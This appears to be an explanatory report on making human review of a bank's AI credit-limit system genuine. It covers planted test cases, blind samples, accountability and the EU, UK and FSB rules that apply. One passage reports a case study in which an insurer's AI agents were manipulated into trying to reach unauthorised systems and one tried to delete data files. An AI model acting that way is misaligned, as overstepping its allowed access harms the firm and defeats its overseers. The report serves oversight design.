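If the reviewer approved all 500 proposals in an hour, at about seven seconds each, the reviewer did not actually review them. Maes should suspend new increases the same day unless recent samples already give good evidence that the AI system is accurate. A week's suspension would delay about 115 proposals, but if 4% of them are wrong, a week of unread approvals would let through about five bad increases, some of which the bank could not fully undo. If the review times look plausible, she can keep the system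 running but lower the maximum increase from €2,000 to, say, €500 while the analyst investigates.

Over the next two weeks, the analyst plants ten wrong proposals and arranges a blind review of 50 approved ones. Maes then has two results to combine:

| | Blind review finds few or no errors | Blind review finds many errors |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer catches most planted cases | Accept the zero for now and keep testing | Suspend, and find out why she misses the real errors |
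| Reviewer misses most planted cases | Keep the lower maximum, and repair or remove the review | Suspend, re-examine past approvals, and repair the review before restarting |

She can define "many" using the stop condition in her mandate, which is six wrong files out of 50. A smaller number does not prove that the system is safe, because even a sample of 50 with no errors is compatible with an error rate as high as 6% among approved proposals. If the analyst found no errors in his earlier monthly samples, totalling 300 files over six months, that limit falls to about 1%, provided that neither the model nor its data has changed since.

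If reviewers do well on the planted cases but many real errors turn up, the planted cases were probably too easy or of the wrong kind. The analyst should look for what the real errors have in common and plant similar cases. If past approvals turn out to be wrong, the bank should start with customers who have not yet spent the extra credit, because it can still lower their limits before they owe more.

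A reviewer who misses most planted cases may need something other than training. Faas and colleagues cite a framework by Sterz and colleagues in which an effective overseer needs four things: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (which exhaustion can undermine), and the motivation to do the job properly. Training improves knowledge but does little for a reviewer who is exhausted or whose manager counts their cases. It also takes time away from reviewing. Staff at eight of the ten airports in GAO's audit said it was sometimes hard to both complete the required training and run the checkpoints.

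If the reviewer misses most planted cases but the AI system makes very few errors, Maes can consider removing the review, after checking how the bank would notice a faulty payroll file without it.

She can accept zero overrides if the log is complete, the reviewer has caught a good share of realistic planted cases, and the blind samples do not contradict the result. With 30 of 40 planted cases caught and no overrides in 500 real ones, she can expect no more than one or two bad increases a month to get through. She still has to decide whether the bank and its customers can bear that many, and write down her reasons. Her acceptance should lapse when the vendor changes the model, an input file changes, a new reviewer takes over or the mandate expires. The analyst then plants ten new cases and starts again.

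## What do laws and supervisors require?

Many of the bank's controls on its AI system are its own choice. EU law requires some of them and voluntary guidance recommends others, but no single rule covers the mandate, the division of roles and the tests of the reviewer together. The UK rules in the table would apply if the bank opened a subsidiary in London.

| Rule | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|
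| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Binding | Apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Binding | Applies since 25 May 2018 |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Binding | Applies since 17 January 2025 |
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, revised version | Binding through national laws | Applies since 20 November 2026 |
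| UK senior managers regime | Binding | Applies to banks since March 2016 |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, rules on automated decisions | Binding | Apply since 5 February 2026 |
| Financial Stability Board's sound practices | Voluntary | Final text of 15 October 2026 |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary | First published in January 2026 |

The AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and this includes the bank's system, which estimates how likely a customer is to fall behind on payments. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, had postponed them. The Act also exempts most systems already in use on the starting date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The bank could therefore run its present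 model for some time without having to meet these duties, though a major new version would probably end the exemption.

### Who has to answer for the system?

Article 26 of the AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. At the bank, these could be the reviewer and the analyst, and Ingrid Maes could be another. The bank could also comply with a dozen overseers and no owner, because the Article leaves it free to organise its own staff. If the bank has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must suspend the system and tell the provider. The Act places this duty on the bank as a company and does not specify who there must make the decision.

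Article 27 comes a little closer to requiring a mandate. Before first using a high-risk system to assess creditworthiness, a lender must write down how the system could affect people's fundamental rights, how people will oversee it, and what the lender will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. Much of the bank's one-page mandate could go into this document, but the Article does not require an owner's signature or an expiry date.

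The UK's senior managers regime makes individuals answerable. Each senior manager in a bank has a written statement of responsibilities, which the bank files with the regulator. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise that manager personally, provided it shows that they did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in their position. The manager of card lending therefore answers for the AI used there, even if AI does not appear in their statement.

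A case without AI helps show what "reasonable steps" means. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform that a sister company had built and was to run. Many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not done enough to ensure TSB managed the risks of relying on this supplier, and had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. A manager who accepted a vendor's word that its credit model was reliable could face similar criticism.

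The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how British financial firms treat their customers, has confirmed that it will apply the regime to AI. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), its chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, said in October 2026 that senior managers should be personally responsible for AI systems and that firms should not leave governance until after deployment. The following month the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out what it expects of firms that develop or deploy AI agents. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether they build the AI or buy it.

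One senior manager may still answer for dozens of AI systems, and several managers may answer for parts of the same one. The head of technology might be responsible for the bank's payroll data, the chief risk officer for the lending policy and the head of card lending for the product. If a faulty payroll file doubles the error rate, the regulator can question at least two of them afterwards, but the regime does not determine which of them should switch the system off immediately. In a large bank, Maes might work a level below the senior managers, so she would own the mandate while her boss answered to the regulator for it. The mandate should name them both and specify what each can do.

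In 2022 two UK regulators, the Bank of England and the FCA, asked firms whether one senior manager should have specific responsibility for AI, and most of those that replied thought it would not help. The FCA does not seem to want new law. Legal 500 reports that Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that the regulator's priority was to make full use of its existing powers.

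The FSB's June 2026 draft guidance is looser on ownership than the UK regime. It suggests that firms document who is responsible at each stage of a system's life, for example in a responsibility matrix, and allows for those people to change. It adds that firms and individuals remain ultimately accountable even when machines do most of the monitoring. A matrix helps people find whom to contact, but one with fifteen names could leave the problem of many hands unsolved.

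The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice from its work with firms. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), it includes 20 short case studies, and the regulator describes its examples of good practice as illustrative. The examples also cover AI that is embedded in another product or that staff use to support their own decisions, so a firm cannot ignore them just because a person makes the final decision.

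The FCA plans to extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses, and having a clear owner will also help with this duty. If the analyst found 48 wrong increases at the end of a quarter, somebody at a British bank would have to decide whether to report them.

### Which actions need more than one person?

The AI Act requires review by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as comparing the faces of people entering a stadium with a database of banned spectators. Under Article 14(5), the stadium could not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority had separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner.

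EU or national law can waive the second check for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if lawmakers consider the check disproportionate. The waiver could remove the protection where people need it most, because police and border guards have some of the strongest reasons to use such systems and can do the most harm with a false match.

The Act's preamble also allows one of the two people to be the person operating the system, and says it may be enough for the system to record both checks automatically. A log with two names does not prove that two people judged independently, so the second person should answer before seeing the first person's answer.

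Having two people confirm a match also doesn't separate authorisation from execution, because either of them could then stop the spectator at the gate. For that kind of separation, the bank has to look to DORA, the EU's law on the resilience of financial firms' computer systems, which was not written for AI. Under detailed DORA rules, banks must give users only the access they need, and must separate duties so that nobody holds a combination of access rights that would let them get round a control. The rules also restrict shared accounts, so that a bank can always tell who did what. Letting the AI system use the reviewer's login would be hard to reconcile with these rules.

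The FSB's draft applies similar ideas to AI agents that carry out financial transactions, especially with customers' money. It suggests human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a value each firm chooses, restrictions on agents' direct access to payment systems, and an audit trail of what agents do. It also suggests giving every agent its own identifier and only the permissions it needs for its task.

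DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study from the final report that supports these limits. A large life insurance company found during testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to access systems they weren't authorized to use. One agent tried to delete data files.

The draft suggests that a person should stand between the agent and the execution of a payment. If the bank applied this to credit limits and had the reviewer type each approved limit into the account system, she would both authorise and execute the change. A second employee could type in the limits instead, or the account system could keep entering them itself, as it does now. I think the account system is the better choice, because it checks the approval every time and the FSB's practices are voluntary.

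The draft also recommends that the staff who monitor a system after launch should not have helped design or develop it. The analyst who reports to the chief risk officer meets this condition, but a data scientist who built the model would not, because she would be checking her own work.

Most British firms with AI agents have not yet had to decide how far to let them act alone. In a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October 2026, 80% of the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire had deployed agents. Legal 500 reports that most of these agents supported decisions that people made and carried out. The survey describes only the firms that took part, so the share of all financial firms that have deployed agents could be quite different.

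### When does a human review count in law?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. It must then provide safeguards, such as the chance to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

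European data protection authorities said in guidelines from 2018 that a company cannot escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidelines, a decision is still solely automated if an employee routinely applies the machine's result without influencing it. The employee needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines are not binding, but it is hard to see how signing off a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, as Cigna's doctors did in the United States, could satisfy them.

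The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a related problem in December 2023. A lender had refused a loan to a German consumer, known as OQ, after receiving a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders it supplied made the decisions.

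The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, borrowers would have a gap in their protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency that knew how it was produced could say that it had decided nothing. The German court that referred the case had observed that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

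The Court of Justice considered whether the agency made a decision, and it did not set a percentage at which a lender draws "strongly" on a score. A lender who agrees with its AI system 99% of the time could therefore still have meaningful review. But the judgment makes it risky for the bank or its vendor to rely on a person at the end of the process if that person almost always follows the score and cannot show why.

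Article 22 may also not cover every decision in the bank's queue. Refusing a loan can clearly affect the applicant significantly. The effect of raising a credit limit is less obvious, though a customer who borrows an extra €1,500 and cannot repay it could reasonably argue that it was significant.

The revised Consumer Credit Directive avoids part of this dispute. If a lender uses automated processing to assess whether a consumer can repay, the consumer can ask for human intervention even if an employee took part in the original decision. They can get an explanation, give their own view and ask the lender to review the result. This process is much closer to the customer conversations that might replace some of the bank's routine reviews.

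The directive also bans lenders from granting credit that a consumer has not requested and explicitly agreed to, and its preamble mentions unilateral increases in credit-card limits. Since November 2026, therefore, the bank in the running example should not raise a customer's limit unless the customer has requested the increase and explicitly agreed to it, even if the reviewer has approved the AI system's proposal. The review is still necessary, because a customer who wants more credit may not be able to repay it.

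The UK's 2025 Act allows most significant automated decisions as long as the company provides safeguards, whereas the Court of Justice treats Article 22 as a general prohibition with exceptions. The Act keeps tighter restrictions on decisions that rely on sensitive data, such as health records. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone assessing this must consider how far the decision depends on profiling.

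Under the UK Act, a rubber-stamped credit decision may therefore be lawful, but only if the lender treats it as automated. The lender must tell the customer about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. A lender that mistakenly believes its reviewer provides meaningful review might give none of its customers these safeguards.

In guidance that predates the Act, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) advises organisations to analyse how often, and why, reviewers accept or reject an AI system's output. If reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may in effect be solely automated. Planted cases that a reviewer has caught could help to show that the assessment was genuine.

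Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, reject or reverse an output, and stop the system. This helps a reviewer who wants to intervene. But a developer could provide a clear warning about overreliance and an easy way to reject proposals, and the reviewer might still approve everything, since even training does not reliably prevent automation bias. The Article does not set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, or require anyone to measure that share.

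Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published by the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, advises organisations to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, such as irreversible ones. It also recommends regular audits of whether human oversight remains effective, partly because people may come to trust an agent too much after it has worked well for a while.

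### Constant approval and constant disagreement

The FSB's June draft comes closest to the rule about zero overrides. It suggests that firms investigate cases where people consistently approve an agent's recommendations unchanged. It also suggests investigating overrides that point to "pervasive misalignment", meaning the agent keeps recommending things the firm does not want. At the bank, a reviewer who rejected 200 of 500 proposals would deserve as much attention as one who rejected none. She might have found a serious fault in the system or be turning down good customers.

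The advice appears in a list of steps for generative AI and AI agents, so it does not strictly cover a conventional credit model. But the draft gives similar advice for all AI systems. It recommends that firms assess whether their overseers are effective, track overrides, look for patterns in them and use what they learn to improve both the AI system and the review. It also recommends performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. NaviHealth's targets did nearly the opposite by measuring how closely staff kept to an algorithm's estimate.

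The FSB strengthened its advice on agents in the final text of October 2026. Besides asking for risk-based approval triggers, it now says that more intensive human oversight will be critical in higher-risk uses, according to CNA. Neither CNA nor PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) mentions the passage on constant approval and misalignment in its account of the final text. A firm that wants to rely on that passage should cite it as part of the June draft unless it finds the same words in the final report.

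The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms adapt their staff controls to treat AI agents as "synthetic employees". The final text instead warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This seems a clear improvement. If a bank tells a human reviewer to clear the queue by Friday, it can assume she knows not to approve everything unread, but it cannot safely assume the same of an agent. Treating the agent as an employee could also suggest that the agent, rather than its owner, is accountable for the result.

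PYMNTS quotes another warning from the final report that an agent's actions and abilities can change over time, especially if it gains new tools or receives new prompts. Maes's regular comparison of the AI system's access with its mandate is meant to catch such changes.

None of these practices became compulsory. GFMA (2026), an association of financial-market firms, had asked the FSB to keep them based on principles and avoid detailed rules. According to DIGIT, the final report describes them as a flexible framework that firms can adapt to their size, complexity and risks. This flexibility is fair to a small lender with three staff, but it also lets a large bank say it follows the guidance without testing its reviewers.

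### Does any rule set a numerical override threshold?

None of these laws or guidance documents sets a minimum or maximum override rate, or specifies how many consecutive approvals should trigger an inquiry. The ICO's guidance mentions target levels for risk but leaves organisations to choose them.

Older European banking rules come closest to setting a threshold. Some banks use their own models to rate borrowers and calculate how much capital they must hold against possible losses. Article 172 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires these banks to document when staff may override a rating and who is responsible for each override. They must also analyse how loans with overridden ratings later perform, including a breakdown by the person responsible. These binding rules make banks check whether overrides turn out to be right, but they do little to address staff who never override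 a rating.

Guidelines from the European Banking Authority add that such a bank should set its own maximum acceptable rate of overrides for each rating system and act if overrides exceed it. A maximum makes sense because frequent overrides may mean that the model is poor or that staff are improving the ratings of borrowers they like. It does not protect against rubber-stamping, since a reviewer who approves everything will always stay below it.

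A legal minimum for overrides would have the same drawbacks as a manager's override quota. Lawmakers could instead require firms to measure what share of errors their reviewers catch, much as airports test screeners by projecting images of weapons onto X-ray scans of bags. No rule described here requires this for AI.

The bank therefore has to set its own trigger for an inquiry. The FSB's draft advises firms to set performance thresholds for AI systems before they see the results, because afterwards they may be tempted to accept whatever happened. The same approach would suit reviewers. Before the vendor shows her a spotless record, Maes should write into the mandate how many proposals without an override will start an inquiry.
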